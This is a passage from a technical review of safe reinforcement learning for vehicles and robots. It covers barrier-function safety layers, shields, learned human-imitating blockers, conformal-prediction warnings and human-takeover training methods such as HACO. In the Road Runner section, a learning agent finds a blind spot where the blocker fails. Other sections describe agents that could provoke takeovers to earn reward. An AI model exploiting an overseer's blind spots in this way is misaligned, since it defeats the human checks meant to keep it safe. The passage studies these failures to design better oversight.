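
With α(h) = 10h, the car could use up its whole margin in one step of a tenth of a second, and the thresholds would match the shield's almost exactly. So the correction at 45 m, though the smallest that satisfies the constraint, is not needed to avoid a crash. The stricter constraint does make the ride smoother. If the agent keeps trying to accelerate, the layer brakes at 2.5 m/s² at first, 4.4 after one second and 5.2 after two, whereas the shield would let the car accelerate until the last moment and then brake fully.

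The choice of h matters more than the choice of α. For cruise control, Ames and colleagues set h to the distance to the vehicle ahead minus τv, where τ is a minimum time gap in seconds. Suppose τ is 2 seconds and the car is travelling at 20 m/s when the stopped vehicle comes into view at 40 m. Then h is 0 and must not decrease, which requires braking at 10 m/s². The car can brake at no more than 6 m/s², so the quadratic program has no solution, even though the car could stop 6.7 m short of the vehicle.

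Ames and colleagues describe a way to avoid this problem. The designer chooses a backup manoeuvre, such as hard braking or a swerve, and defines h as the smallest safety margin the system would have while carrying it out. If the backup is full braking, h is the gap minus the stopping distance. A solution then exists whenever h is not negative, because the backup manoeuvre is one.

### Masking, replacement and projection

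Krasowski and colleagues sort methods with hard safety guarantees by what they do to the agent's action. Masking lets the agent choose only from safe actions, as a preemptive shield does. Replacement swaps an unsafe action for any safe one, and projection changes it to the nearest safe one. For the car at 45 m with the barrier rule, the safe range is braking between 2.5 and 6 m/s². If the agent proposes to accelerate, projection brakes at 2.5 m/s², while replacement uses either a random value from the range or a fixed fallback such as 6 m/s².

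Masking is simple for a short list of actions but awkward for continuous ones. Krasowski and colleagues propose squeezing the agent's full range of actions into the safe range, but their version requires both ranges to have the same centre. The car's full range runs from braking at 6 m/s² to accelerating at 2 m/s², so its centre is braking at 2 m/s². That is unsafe at 45 m, so this form of masking would leave the car with no actions.

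They compared the three methods on balancing a pendulum and stabilising a simulated quadrotor that moves in two dimensions, with five learning algorithms and ten runs of each. All three prevented every violation, as expected from the theory. The unprotected agents still caused violations after their learning had levelled off. On the quadrotor, the method that replaces unsafe actions with random safe ones earned the most reward on average and intervened least often.

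Small numerical errors sometimes left the optimisation in projection without a solution, so projection needed a fallback. It also placed the corrected action at the edge of the safe range, which often left few safe actions for the next step. Krasowski and colleagues advise against projection unless the designer already has a barrier function or a similar formulation.

I would not carry that advice over to driving without further tests.

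Both tasks reward holding a position, but a car also has to make progress and keep its passengers comfortable, and random braking does neither. Xu, Sayed and Alrifaee (2026) favour a form of projection in a later comparison in traffic, *Safeguarding Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Connected and Automated Vehicles*. They object that replacement can jump from the agent's action straight to full braking.

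### What each kind of constraint guarantees

When the constraint comes from known dynamics, the guarantee is a proof that relies on the same kinds of assumptions as a shield's. If disturbances such as wind have a known maximum, the designer can include it in the equations.

The limits of the controls can also change during a drive. *Adaptive Control Barrier Functions for Safety-Critical Systems* (2020) extends the method to this case and again tests it on cruise control. Suppose the road turns wet when the car is at 45 m, and its best braking drops from 6 to 5 m/s². The margin h falls at once from 11.7 to 5.0 m, and the layer now requires braking at 3.75 m/s². If the same thing happens at 36 m, h falls from 2.7 to −4 m, and the car cannot stop in time even if the layer adapts.

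No comparable proof exists for a learned constraint. Dalal and colleagues prove that their formula finds the nearest action that satisfies the learned constraint, but they do not prove that the constraint itself is correct. Krasowski and colleagues therefore class the method with those that offer probabilistic guarantees and sometimes let an unsafe action through.

Even a small error in the learned model can cause a collision. Suppose the layer measures h correctly but its network overestimates the effect of braking by 10%. The error hardly matters at first, because the layer measures the gap again at every step and brakes a little harder. Near the end, however, it commands about 5.5 m/s² when the car needs the full 6 m/s², and the car hits the stopped vehicle at about 2 m/s. An extra margin of half a metre would prevent this. To choose that margin, the designer must know the largest error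 the network can make in traffic, which can't be determined from a low average error on the training data.

### Filters in simulated traffic

With many vehicles, it again becomes hard to find an acceptable control. Xu and colleagues explain that the usual barrier condition constrains only the next step. In dense traffic, vehicles can approach each other so quickly that no control within the limits of the brakes and steering satisfies this condition. Some earlier systems then make an emergency stop, which is not guaranteed to be safe.

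Their filter applies the backup idea to a group of vehicles. At each step, it predicts what would happen if every vehicle braked to a stop along its route. It sets h to the smallest distance to another vehicle or a lane boundary during this braking, minus a required clearance. The filter then changes the learned policy's action only as much as needed to satisfy the barrier condition. Each vehicle broadcasts its state and route once per step and computes its own correction.

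Xu and colleagues tested the filter in simulation on maps of a real roundabout and a real intersection. It prevented all the collisions that the learned policies would otherwise have caused. The alternatives they tried, including one-step barrier filters and a method that replaces unsafe actions with a backup, braked fully far more often, allowed collisions or lost their guarantee. In a further test based on recorded roundabout traffic, with 1,264 human-driven vehicles over 115 km, the filtered policies had no collisions and a median travel time 14% shorter than the human drivers'.

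That is a good result for a method often criticized as too cautious, but the comparison is with people, so it does not show how much time the filter itself adds. The collision count alone is not strong evidence either, because zero collisions in 115 km is compatible with a true rate as high as one every 38 km. The proof is stronger evidence, but it assumes that all the automated vehicles cooperate, that their messages arrive without loss or delay, and that they move exactly as the model predicts.

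In *Beyond Safety Filtering*, two of the same researchers, Xu and Alrifaee (2026), do without the filter. They argue that correcting actions during the drive becomes computationally difficult when many vehicles constrain one another, so they instead penalize violations of the barrier condition during training. At a simulated four-way intersection with model-sized cars, this gave a higher total score than penalties based on distance or time to collision, and it depended less on careful tuning. The score adds one point for each vehicle that gets through, subtracts one for each collision, and includes a small penalty for rough driving. One more vehicle getting through therefore offsets a collision in the score, and without the filter, nothing blocks a dangerous action while the cars are driving.

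### When every correction is unsafe

Suppose the car is travelling at 20 m/s and another car cuts in 6 m ahead at a steady 10 m/s. The first car must lose 10 m/s of relative speed, which takes 10²/(2 × 6) = 8.3 m at a deceleration of 6 m/s². The margin is 6 − 8.3 = −2.3 m, so a collision is certain unless the car can swerve.

The barrier rule now requires h to rise at 2.3 m/s, which would take braking at 7.4 m/s². Ames and colleagues prove that a controller obeying the rule brings the system back if noise pushes it out of the safe set, but the proof holds only if a suitable control also exists outside the set. No such control exists here, because even full braking only stops h from falling. A solver that respects the brake limit finds no solution, so the outcome depends on the fallback. If the fallback is full braking, the cars collide at a relative speed of 5.3 m/s instead of 10 m/s.

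The closed-form solution of Dalal and colleagues includes no brake limit. It would output 7.4 m/s² and the car would brake at its limit of 6 m/s², which happens to be the best it can do in its lane. The method is less reliable when there is also a vehicle close behind. Braking hard then violates the constraint on the gap behind, and braking gently violates the one on the gap ahead, but the formula corrects only for the constraint with the largest λ. Because λ depends on the units of the signals, measuring one gap in metres and the other in centimetres could change which constraint is corrected, and therefore which vehicle the car hits.

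Swerving into an empty lane might avoid a collision, but the layer in this example would not do it. Its h depends only on the gap and the speeds, so steering has no effect on h. The designer would have to build a swerve into the backup manoeuvre beforehand, along with a check that the next lane is free.

The published guarantees mostly exclude such cases. Xu and colleagues assume that collisions are avoidable at the start and remain so whenever a new vehicle appears. Krasowski and colleagues note that many methods aim only for "legal" or "passive" safety, under which an unavoidable collision caused by someone else does not count as a violation. This is a reasonable way to assign blame, but a system can crash and still have a perfect safety record under that definition.

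A designer can instead make the car slow down before a cut-in happens. To avoid a collision if the slower vehicle cuts in at 6 m, the car must pass it at no more than 18.5 m/s. For a cut-in at 2 m, the limit is 14.9 m/s. The car would have to slow down like this for every vehicle it overtakes, although few of them will cut in. A driver who sees a flashing indicator can slow down for that vehicle alone, but the layer can do so only if its constraint includes the indicator.

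## A person who blocks actions, and the classifier that replaces them

Shields and safety layers require someone to define the danger mathematically beforehand, and for many tasks nobody knows how. Feldman, Vincent and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction*, give the example of a surgical robot, whose safe handling of soft tissue is hard to specify mathematically. They add that safety can depend on personal preference, because people differ in how fast they will let a drone fly near them. Even without a formula, a person can watch the machine and stop it when it does something unacceptable.

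An agent may need millions of actions to learn a task, which is more than a person can watch, so researchers have tried recording a person's decisions for a while and then training a program to imitate them.

### From a table to a classifier

*Agent-Agnostic Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) places a program between the agent and its environment. Actions, states and rewards pass through this program, where a person can change any of them. Because the person doesn't access the agent's internals, the same program works with any learning algorithm.

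One example of blocking is a grid with lava pits, where reaching the goal earns 1 point and falling into lava loses 200. When the agent tries to step into lava, the person blocks the action, and the agent stays where it is and receives a penalty of at least 200 points. The program stores this state-action pair in a table and blocks it automatically from then on. The person can stop supervising once the table holds every catastrophic pair.

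Abel and colleagues also show how to block actions with imperfect knowledge. Suppose the person's estimate of each action's value is wrong by at most β. The program blocks every action whose estimated value is more than 2β below the highest estimate. This never blocks the best action, because at worst its estimate is β too low and another action's is β too high. By similar reasoning, any allowed action is at most 4β worse than the best one. If β is 5 points, the agent can lose up to 20 points in a single choice, and these losses can add up over many choices. The rule therefore prevents catastrophes only if they are much more than 4β worse than the best action.

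A table does not work for a car, because the exact same state hardly ever recurs. For such cases, Abel and colleagues propose training a classifier on the person's decisions and letting the person leave once the classifier passes a test on examples it was not trained on. They did not try this with a real person. In their safety experiment, a program did the blocking in a simplified version of Pong with a speed limit for the paddle. After 400,000 actions, an unprotected agent performed almost as well as the protected one, but its total reward over that period was about five times worse.

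### Four and a half hours of watching

Saunders and colleagues, including two of the same researchers, ran the experiment with people later that year. Two members of the team acted as overseers for agents learning three Atari games. For about 4.5 hours per game, the overseer watched every frame, with the game slowed to human speed. If the agent proposed a catastrophic action, the overseer sent a safe action to the game instead, and the agent received a penalty in place of its reward. The computer stored each state and proposed action, along with whether the overseer had blocked it.

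The researchers then paused the game and trained the Blocker, a small neural network, to predict the overseer's decisions from the image and the proposed action. The Blocker gives each action a score between 0 and 1 and blocks any action that scores above a threshold. A missed catastrophe is much worse than a needless block, so the threshold can start very low, even though this blocks many harmless actions. The researchers can then raise it gradually until the agent can learn the game. The Blocker then replaced the overseer, and the game ran at full speed for 12 to 24 hours. The Blocker stays on even after the agent has become good at the game.

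The Blocker learned which actions to stop, but not which ones to use instead. Saunders and colleagues wrote a simple replacement rule for each game:

| Game | Catastrophe | What happened after a block | Result with the Blocker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | The paddle enters a zone at the bottom of the screen | The paddle moved up | No catastrophes |
| Space Invaders | The agent shoots its own defensive barriers | The same action without firing | No catastrophes |
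| Road Runner | The agent loses a life on the first level | The agent had to choose again | Deaths per frame fell from 0.005 to 0.0001 |

In Road Runner, the Blocker always let through the action it rated least dangerous, so that the agent always had an available action. If every action was fatal, the agent died. For a car, the rules for replacing blocked actions would be the hard part, since braking is sometimes the wrong choice. *Human-in-the-Loop Methods for Data-Driven and Reinforcement Learning Systems* (2020) describes an alternative by Hilleli and El-Yaniv, in which a classifier detects unsafe states and hands control to a policy trained on human demonstrations.

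Without oversight, agents caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game, so the two zeros are a real achievement. The agents with oversight also played well. In Pong, the same Blocker stopped every catastrophe by agents with other designs, including one that the researchers had previously rewarded for entering the forbidden zone. But these catastrophes were very simple. A person could have written the rule for the Pong zone in one line, so the experiment's clearest success was on a task that did not need a person to block actions.

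### The corner of the screen in Road Runner

Road Runner, in which the player is a bird chased by a coyote, is closer to the problem that human oversight is supposed to solve, because the agent can die in many ways. The agent can also benefit from dying, because losing a life at the right moment lets it repeat part of the first level, where it earns more points than on the harder second level.

An early version of the Blocker prevented most deaths for 16 million frames. Then the death rate rose almost to the level of an agent without oversight. In videos, the agent ran along the very top of the screen to the right-hand corner and waited there for the coyote. Saunders and colleagues presume that the Blocker made mistakes there because this position looks unlike the others in the game. The agent found the weakness by trying many things at random, without a plan to defeat the Blocker, and reinforcement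 learning strengthened whatever the Blocker allowed and earned points.

The researchers spent 20 minutes correcting wrong labels in the 20,000 frames used to train the Blocker, then trained it again. Deaths fell from one every 500 frames to one every 10,000. A few mistakes by overseers who knew exactly what they were looking for had therefore multiplied the number of deaths by 20.

Testing the classifier on held-out examples gives limited protection against such failures. If it recognises all 120 catastrophes in a test set, its true miss rate could still be as high as 2.5%, at 95% confidence. Even that figure assumes that future catastrophes resemble the test examples, which may not hold because an agent that is still learning keeps changing which states it visits.

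### Why penalties did not stop the catastrophes

Saunders and colleagues trained some agents that they penalised for catastrophes but did not block. These agents caused far fewer catastrophes than agents without oversight, but they never stopped causing them, even though the penalty in Pong and Road Runner was larger than the most reward they could earn in an episode.

One possible explanation is that the agent chose its actions partly at random. To check this, the researchers counted how often a Pong agent attempted catastrophes while the Blocker was on. The ordinary agent made 0.012 attempts per episode, or about one in every 83 episodes. The rate rose to 0.079 when the agent always took the action it rated highest, so removing the randomness alone did not help. The rate fell to 0.003 when the researchers stopped the learning but kept the randomness, and to zero when they removed both.

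The agent was apparently forgetting what it had learned. A neural network uses the same weights for every state, so an update based on recent play also changes its behaviour in states it has not visited lately. An agent that avoids the forbidden zone receives no new penalties there, so nothing in its recent experience corrects the drift. Even after the agent had mastered Pong, its probability of taking a catastrophic action varied between one in a billion and 0.3. When the probability is high, the agent soon takes the action, receives the penalty and learns to avoid it again. The Blocker avoids this cycle because its weights stay fixed after training.

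### What the labels cost

The overseer's time is the product of three numbers:

time = (time per label) × (observations per catastrophe) × (catastrophes needed)

In Pong, the overseer took 0.8 seconds per observation and saw one attempted catastrophe in every 166 observations. Training the Blocker required 120 attempted catastrophes, so the overseer had to spend 0.8 × 166 × 120 = 15,936 seconds, or about 4.4 hours.

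The middle number was low only because the agent was a beginner. After about 200,000 frames it had learned to avoid the zone, and its attempts to enter fell to as few as one in 100,000 observations. Collecting the same 120 examples from an agent that careful would have taken 0.8 × 100,000 × 120 = 9.6 million seconds, which is about 110 days of continuous watching, or 333 eight-hour working days. Even at a tenth of a second per observation, which Saunders and colleagues treat as the limit of human speed, it would take two weeks without a break.

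The safer the agent, the longer its Blocker takes to train, because the agent attempts fewer catastrophic actions for the Blocker to learn from. It took 120 examples to teach a Blocker even a rule as simple as staying away from the bottom of the screen. If a driving agent attempts something catastrophic once in ten hours, the overseer would need 1,200 hours on the road to see that many examples, and would have to stop the car in time each time.

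Blocking makes the shortage of examples worse. In Space Invaders, the agent starts on the left. Once the overseer had blocked it from shooting the left-hand barrier, it stayed to the left of that barrier and rarely came near the other two. The researchers estimated that collecting examples there would have taken 70 hours. They solved this by starting some episodes in the middle or on the right of the screen.

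Saunders and colleagues suggest using agents that seek out catastrophes early on, so that the person sees many in a short time. This is sensible in a simulator, but on a road it would create more situations where the person must not make a mistake. They also suggest letting the person rest while the agent is far from danger, but then a program has to decide when to call the person back, and it must not miss any new kind of catastrophe.

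### Learning from 25 failures

More recent methods need far fewer examples. Feldman and colleagues ask a person to watch runs of a finished policy, possibly in simulation, and stop each run when it becomes unsafe. The person does not have to supply a safer action. The program stores the state at which each unsafe run ended and later warns whenever the robot comes too close to one of these states.

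Conformal prediction, a statistical method for setting thresholds, determines how close a new state must be to a stored one to trigger a warning. Suppose the person has stopped 25 runs and accepts that the system may miss 20% of future failures. For each of the 25 stored states, the program measures the distance to its nearest neighbour among the others. It sorts these distances and uses the 21st smallest as the threshold, because 21 is (25 + 1) × 0.8 rounded up. If future failures come from the same distribution as the stored ones, the system will on average warn of at least 80% of them by the time the person would have stopped the run. A warning at that point may be too late for a fast car, but the person can stop runs early, or the program can store the state from a few steps before.

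In a simulated test, a drone whose controller's model left out some obstacles crashed into them in 52% of its runs. A warning system trained on 25 unsafe runs prevented every collision in 50 test flights.

A stricter guarantee needs more failures. Guaranteeing that the warning system misses at most 1% of failures takes at least 99 stopped runs, and guaranteeing at most 0.1% takes 999. A safe policy can use a weaker warning system, because the chance of a failure without warning is at most the miss rate times the policy's failure rate. If a policy fails once in 10,000 runs and the system misses 20% of failures, a failure without warning would happen at most once in 50,000 runs. But the person would still have to wait through about 250,000 runs to see the first 25 failures.

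The guarantee also holds only for the policy that the person watched. A reinforcement learning agent keeps changing its policy, and it may move toward the states where the warning system fails, as the Road Runner agent did.

### How many safe actions a strict threshold blocks

*Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (Mootz, Amani and Akhavian, 2026) uses conformal prediction to set the threshold of a learned filter and measures how many harmless actions the filter then blocks. The filters replace a blocked action with braking. In the test, a ball has to cross a simulated maze containing one block, which only the camera can detect. A simulator, not a person, labelled the data. With a threshold meant to let through at most 2% of dangerous actions, three filters let through 1.8% to 2.1% of them and blocked 30%, 32% and 16% of the safe ones.

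The best of the three filters had its own image-processing network, trained only on safety labels, and let through 2.9% of the dangerous actions that involved the block. The filter that was worst at noticing the block let through 15.3%. It used the compressed images of a world model, a network trained to predict what will happen next, and the compression had discarded the block. This filter still kept to its overall limit because it recognised dangers from the walls, so a filter can have a low average miss rate and still miss many dangers of one kind.

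A planner without any filter reached 72% of the reachable goals, and 11% of all its runs ended in contact with the block. With the best filter, the planner still reached 72%, and contacts fell to 1%. With the filter based on the world model's images, the planner reached only 39%. The 2% limit assumes dangers like those in the calibration data, which came from random actions. Mootz and colleagues leave extending it to a planner's own actions for future work.

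### Treating the unfamiliar as dangerous

Another way to handle situations like the corner in Road Runner is to block actions whose outcomes the filter cannot predict reliably. In *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) train several networks on the same data to predict an action's outcome. The networks' predictions tend to be similar in familiar situations and different in new ones. If the difference exceeds a threshold, the filter counts the outcome as a failure and steers the robot away from such outcomes in advance.

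Seo and colleagues tested their filter on a simulated robot arm that has to pull out the middle block of a stack without toppling the top one. Over 1,000 starting positions, the arm failed in 41% of runs without a filter, in 30% with an ordinary learned filter and in 20% with theirs. The new filter intervened in 38% of steps, compared with 7% for the ordinary one, and the share of runs that ran out of time rose from 1% to 8%. A 20% failure rate is far too high for driving, and the researchers say their method does not guarantee zero failures. Networks trained on the same data can also agree on a wrong answer.

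### Letting other models do the labelling

Vision-language models, which process images together with text, might replace the human labels. In *Assessing Vision-Language Models for Early Prediction of Unsafe Situations in Robotics*, Farooq, Arrieta and colleagues (2026) used three such models to classify 34,912 recorded frames from mobile robots as safe, potentially unsafe or unsafe. They call the results promising, but Qwen, which classified the frames best, often did not give the best early warnings. The study used only recordings, so it did not test how a robot would perform under the models' supervision.

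A cheaper method compares each image with captions describing safe and dangerous scenes. In *It Is Not Seeing the Hazard*, Tetteh and Fleming (2026) examined a score of this kind on a simulated racing car and concluded that it mostly measures how much the image resembles a car on a racetrack. The score fell about 20 steps before a collision, but it fell clearly when obstacles were far away and hardly at all when they were near. Negating the "safe" captions made almost no difference. In MetaDrive, a driving simulator with generated roads and traffic, the score did not change before collisions, and agents trained with it had about as many catastrophes as agents trained with a constant in its place. Without that comparison, someone might have credited the score with the improvement in the agents' safety record.

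Automation has gone furthest on real robot arms. *UniIntervene++* (Lin, Deng and colleagues, 2026) trains a program that chooses, as the robot learns, between the robot's own policy, a controller that steers back to a demonstrated path, and a sequence of programmed movements. Over five tasks, such as inserting a USB plug and folding a towel, people controlled the arm for 0.77% of the time, compared with 54% for HIL-SERL, an earlier method in which an operator makes the corrections. The average success rate rose from 84% to 90%. However, the program learns from task rewards minus a penalty for using assistance, and a person still has to be ready to override it when the arm does something dangerous.

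## Human takeover as a way to train driving agents

Blocking an action marks it as bad but does not show what the supervisor would have done instead. In driving, the right response may take several seconds to carry out. In a takeover, the supervisor carries out that response and then hands control back, so the intervention both averts the danger and demonstrates how to escape it.

Suppose the car is approaching a stopped vehicle at 20 m/s and the agent is still accelerating with 45 m to go. The supervisor takes over and brakes at 5 m/s², which stops the car after four seconds and 40 m. At ten decisions a second, this gives the computer 40 states, each paired with the supervisor's action. We can also infer that the supervisor rejected what the agent was doing at the moment of takeover and tolerated what it did before. Training methods differ mainly in how much of this information they use.

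### Giving the person the wheel

DAgger has an expert label the states that a half-trained copy reaches, which is awkward when the expert is a person in a car. In *HG-DAgger*, Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018) attribute this to the weighted coin toss that standard DAgger uses at every step to decide whether the car executes the person's action or the copy's. The steering wheel then responds only some of the time, which feels like lag to the driver. People change how they steer to compensate, which makes their labels worse.

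In HG-DAgger, the human-gated version of DAgger, the person takes over when they judge that the car has entered an unsafe region. They keep full control until the car is safe again, then hand control back to the agent. The program adds only the person's actions during these recoveries to the training data and retrains the agent to imitate them.

Kelly and colleagues tested this on a car that had to weave between stationary cars about 30 m apart on a two-lane road. Every method started from a policy cloned from 10,000 human actions and received up to 2,000 more in each of five rounds. In simulation, HG-DAgger learned faster and more steadily than DAgger or cloning alone, judged by collisions and departures from the road. DAgger became unstable in the later rounds, when the learned policy was in control more often, and the researchers suspect the apparent lag was the cause. They also ran the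 experiment on a real car, with simulated obstacles and a safety driver watching throughout. They warn that HG-DAgger does not suit tasks in which a person cannot quickly recognise and react to danger.

### A trained policy in the instructor's seat

HG-DAgger does not use the agent's rejected proposals or the driving that nobody corrected. *Safe Driving via Expert Guided Policy Optimization* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2021) uses both. Its method, EGPO, is a form of reinforcement learning, so the agent also learns from rewards while it drives. A policy trained in advance replaces the human instructor and takes over whenever its own probability of choosing the agent's action falls below a threshold.

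In the takeover states, the learning rule lowers the estimated value of the agent's proposals and raises that of the expert's actions. But the agent could still earn a high reward by provoking takeovers, because the expert then drives well on its behalf. Peng and colleagues therefore limit the expected number of takeover steps per episode to C and solve

maximise E[ total reward − λ × (takeover steps − C) ]

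with discounting left out here for simplicity. The program raises the price λ while the agent exceeds the limit and lowers it again afterwards.

In simulated driving, EGPO was safer than the baselines both during and after training. However, it requires a policy that can already drive well, which must be trained first. The experiments also provide little evidence about human supervisors, because they used a program that checks every action, while a person's attention can lapse.

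### How HACO learns from a takeover

Three of the same researchers then put a person in the expert's place and removed the reward altogether. Li and colleagues call the result Human-AI Copilot Optimization, or HACO. During training, the car follows a mixture of two policies:

π_b(a | s) = π_n(a | s) × (1 − I(s, a)) + π_h(a | s) × G(s)

π_b is the policy the car follows, π_n is the agent's policy and π_h is the person's. I is 1 for an action the person would reject, and G(s) is the probability that the agent proposes such an action in state s. Suppose the agent accelerates with probability 0.3, coasts with probability 0.5 and brakes with probability 0.2. If the person rejects acceleration and always brakes instead, G is 0.3, and the car coasts with probability 0.5 and brakes with probability 0.5.

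Without a reward, the agent needs some other measure of how good an action is. HACO estimates a proxy value Q(s, a), which only has to rank actions as the person would. At every takeover step, the program adjusts Q to reduce

Q(s, agent's action) − Q(s, person's action),

so the person's action moves up and the agent's moves down. This covers only the states in which the person was driving. To spread the values to other states, the program also uses the standard update from reinforcement learning with the reward left out. It pulls the value of each executed action toward the discounted value of the state that follows.

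A HACO agent assigns a low value to accelerating at 45 m as soon as the supervisor takes over there, whereas an ordinary agent learns this only from crashes.

The update also includes a bonus for entropy, a measure of how evenly a policy spreads its choices. Without this bonus, the agent might repeat the few manoeuvres it already knows and rarely visit other states that the person would allow. It would then seldom reach high-value states, and their values would not spread to earlier states.

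The agent also pays a cost for causing a takeover:

C = 1 − cos(angle between the agent's action and the person's)

We can picture each action as an arrow, with steering along one axis and throttle or brake along the other. C is 0 if the two arrows point the same way, 1 if they are at right angles and 2 if they are opposite. HACO charges this cost only at the first step of a takeover, because the agent's action at that step is the one the person rejected. The policy then maximises

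Q(s, a) − α log π_n(a | s) − Q_int(s, a),

where α sets the size of the entropy bonus and Q_int is the expected discounted sum of future intervention costs.

A fixed penalty for each takeover would be simpler, but it could penalize the agent for correcting its own mistake, because people react late and the agent may already be correcting it when they take over. When Li and colleagues tried a fixed penalty, the trained agent never left its starting position. With no penalty, the agent came to rely on human takeovers, as discussed in a later section.

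The cosine also has a weakness, since it compares only the direction of the two actions. If the agent brakes at 1 m/s² and the person at 6 m/s², and neither steers, C is 0, so the agent is not penalized for braking far too gently. Only the ranking in Q discourages this.

### Thirty violations in fifty minutes

Li and colleagues tested HACO in the MetaDrive simulator, on roads with traffic, cones and warning triangles. The agent controls steering, throttle and brake. It receives its own speed and heading, its distance to the edges of the road, directions to the destination, and 240 distance readings like those of a laser scanner. Each collision counts as one safety violation. The agents trained on 50 scenes and then drove without a supervisor in 50 others. A drive succeeded if the agent reached the destination.

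The main comparison was with soft actor-critic (SAC), a common reinforcement learning algorithm. One version received a penalty for each collision, and another had a limit on expected collisions.

| Driver | Training steps | Violations in training | Test success | Test violations per episode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HACO | 30,000 | 30 | 0.83 | 0.79 |
| SAC with a penalty | 1,000,000 | 2,768 | 0.82 | 0.73 |
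| SAC with a limit | 1,000,000 | 1,840 | 0.73 | 0.72 |
| Cloning from one hour of human driving | 36,000 recorded | None | 0.01 | 1.00 |
| Human | – | – | 0.98 | 0.16 |

Training took about 50 minutes. The car executed the person's action in 8,316 of the 30,000 steps (28%), though the person had to watch all of them. The agent reached the success rate of the best ordinary baseline with 92 times fewer violations and without a reward function, which was a striking result for 2022.

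Most of that factor comes from the shorter training. HACO needed 33 times fewer steps than SAC, but its violations per thousand steps were only 2.8 times lower, at 1.0 against 2.8. Comparing these rates is a little unfair to HACO, because SAC could do much of its driving after it had learned the task. But even with a person's hands on the steering wheel, HACO averaged a violation every 100 seconds. After training, the HACO agent was no safer than the SAC agents and had about five times as many violations as the human driver.

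The evidence is also thin. The main result rests on three runs, each experiment had one human subject, and most variations ran only once. In one of these, the person took over less often and drove for longer each time, and test success fell to 0.40. That suggests the style of supervision matters a great deal, though one run is not enough to be sure. In a second simulator, CARLA, an agent trained for 8,000 steps reached its destination in 35% of test drives in an unfamiliar town. That matched a standard algorithm trained for 500,000 steps, but the rate is poor for both.

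HACO's agents also drove slowly and gave way often at intersections. Li and colleagues attribute this to the supervisor, who usually rescued the car by slowing down. Braking can also disturb the vehicles behind, so *HAIM-DRL* (Huang, Sheng and colleagues, 2024) takes a HACO-like method and adds a second cost, which penalizes the agent for disrupting the traffic behind it.

### What the safety proof assumes about the person

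Li and colleagues also prove an upper bound on the expected discounted number of failures during training. The proof makes two assumptions about the supervisor:

1. In every state, the person's own action is unsafe with probability at most ε.
2. In every state, the share of actions that are unsafe but that the person would let through is at most κ.

If K′ measures how wide a range of actions the person tolerates, the steps of the proof give

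expected failures ≤ [ ε + κ + γεK′ / (1 − γ) ] / (1 − γ).

The published formula has ε² in place of the second ε, apparently by mistake. With γ = 0.99, ε = 1 in 100,000, κ = 1 in 10,000 and K′ = 1, the corrected formula gives a bound of 0.11 failures, while the published one gives 0.011.

The second assumption has a more serious problem. κ measures how many unsafe actions the person would overlook, not how often the agent chooses them. The proof connects the two by treating the agent's probability density as never greater than 1, which is false once the agent concentrates on a narrow range of steering and braking. An agent that learned to favour the actions its supervisor overlooks, as the Road Runner agent did with its Blocker, could fail much more often than the bound allows.

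### Correcting states the car has not reached

HACO pushes the values of the person's action and the agent's action apart without fixing either value. *Learning from Active Human Involvement through Proxy Value Propagation* (Peng, Mo and colleagues, 2025) assigns a high value to each action the person demonstrates and a low one to each action the person overrides. The usual value updates then spread these labels to the states where the agent drove alone. *Data-Efficient Learning from Human Interventions for Mobile Robots* (Peng, Liu and Zhou, 2025) uses +1 and −1 as the labels. With a discount factor of 0.99, an action that leads in ten steps to a state with an action labeled +1 would get a value of about 0.99¹⁰ = 0.90. People have used several kinds of controller to train agents with Proxy Value Propagation, including an agent that drives in the video game Grand Theft Auto V.

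A supervisor who takes over while the car is still safe never demonstrates what to do in the dangerous states that would have come next, which is a problem for all these methods. The agent may later enter one of those states and repeat its mistake. *Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions* (Cai, Peng and Zhou, 2025) therefore also applies each correction to predicted states.

Once a second, their program predicts where the car would go if the agent held its current action for ten steps. It draws this path on the supervisor's screen, in red if it leads to a collision and in green if it looks safe. If the supervisor expects a failure, they take over. The agent learns to imitate the person's actions, as in HG-DAgger. For each of the first L states on the predicted path, the program also stores a label saying that the person's action is better than the agent's. The loss for one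 label is

−log σ( β log π(person's action | s̃) − β log π(agent's action | s̃) )

where s̃ is the predicted state, π is the agent's policy, β is a constant and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). The loss shrinks as the policy makes the person's action more likely relative to the agent's. In this way the agent can learn about dangerous states without entering them.

Nobody knows what the person would have done in a state that never occurred, so all L labels use the action from the moment of takeover. Suppose the agent is coasting at 20 m/s and the supervisor starts braking at 4.4 m/s² with 46 m to go, just enough to stop in time. Four steps later, a coasting car would be 38 m away and need 5.3 m/s². Ten steps later, it would be 26 m away and need 7.7 m/s², more than its brakes can deliver. The labels still correctly rank braking above coasting, but they teach the agent to brake too gently. For a swerve,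 even the ranking may become wrong, because the car may soon have to steer back.

Cai and colleagues capture this compromise in a theorem. Under mild conditions, the agent's shortfall relative to the person is at most of the order of

√(training error + label error) + coverage error.

The coverage error measures how much the labelled states differ from those the agent will visit. A larger L reduces this error but increases the label error. In MetaDrive, test success was highest with L = 4, or 0.4 seconds of driving. With two states, the labels covered too few of the risky situations, and with many more than four, too many labels were inaccurate. The choice of L depends on the task, and the researchers used six for a robot arm that fits a ring over a peg.

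With a human supervisor, the agent reached a success rate of 76% after 10,000 steps, of which the person drove 2,900. A later section compares this with methods in which the agent decides when to call for help. In a further test with a trained policy as supervisor, the full method reached 81%. Imitating only the supervisor's actual driving gave 42%, and imitating the same action in the predicted states, without marking the agent's action as worse, gave 36%. The predicted states therefore helped only when the agent's action was also marked as worse.

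The displayed path can mislead the supervisor. The fastest version of the predictor treats every other vehicle as stationary, so the screen could show a safe path next to a car that is about to cut in. That version still did almost as well as an exact simulation of the next second, with 78% success. But all the experiments took place in simulation, and Cai and colleagues assume that the supervisor always knows the best correction.

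### Robots in a corridor

Peng and colleagues also trained two robots outside the simulator, one with four legs and one with wheels, using Proxy Value Propagation plus a term for imitating the person's actions directly. The wheeled robot learned to travel along a corridor 2.5 m wide, past obstacles and walking people, using only colour and depth images. Both robots learned to follow a person around an empty car park. Each training run had 2,000 steps at five decisions a second, or about seven minutes of supervision, and the whole process took less than 15 minutes.

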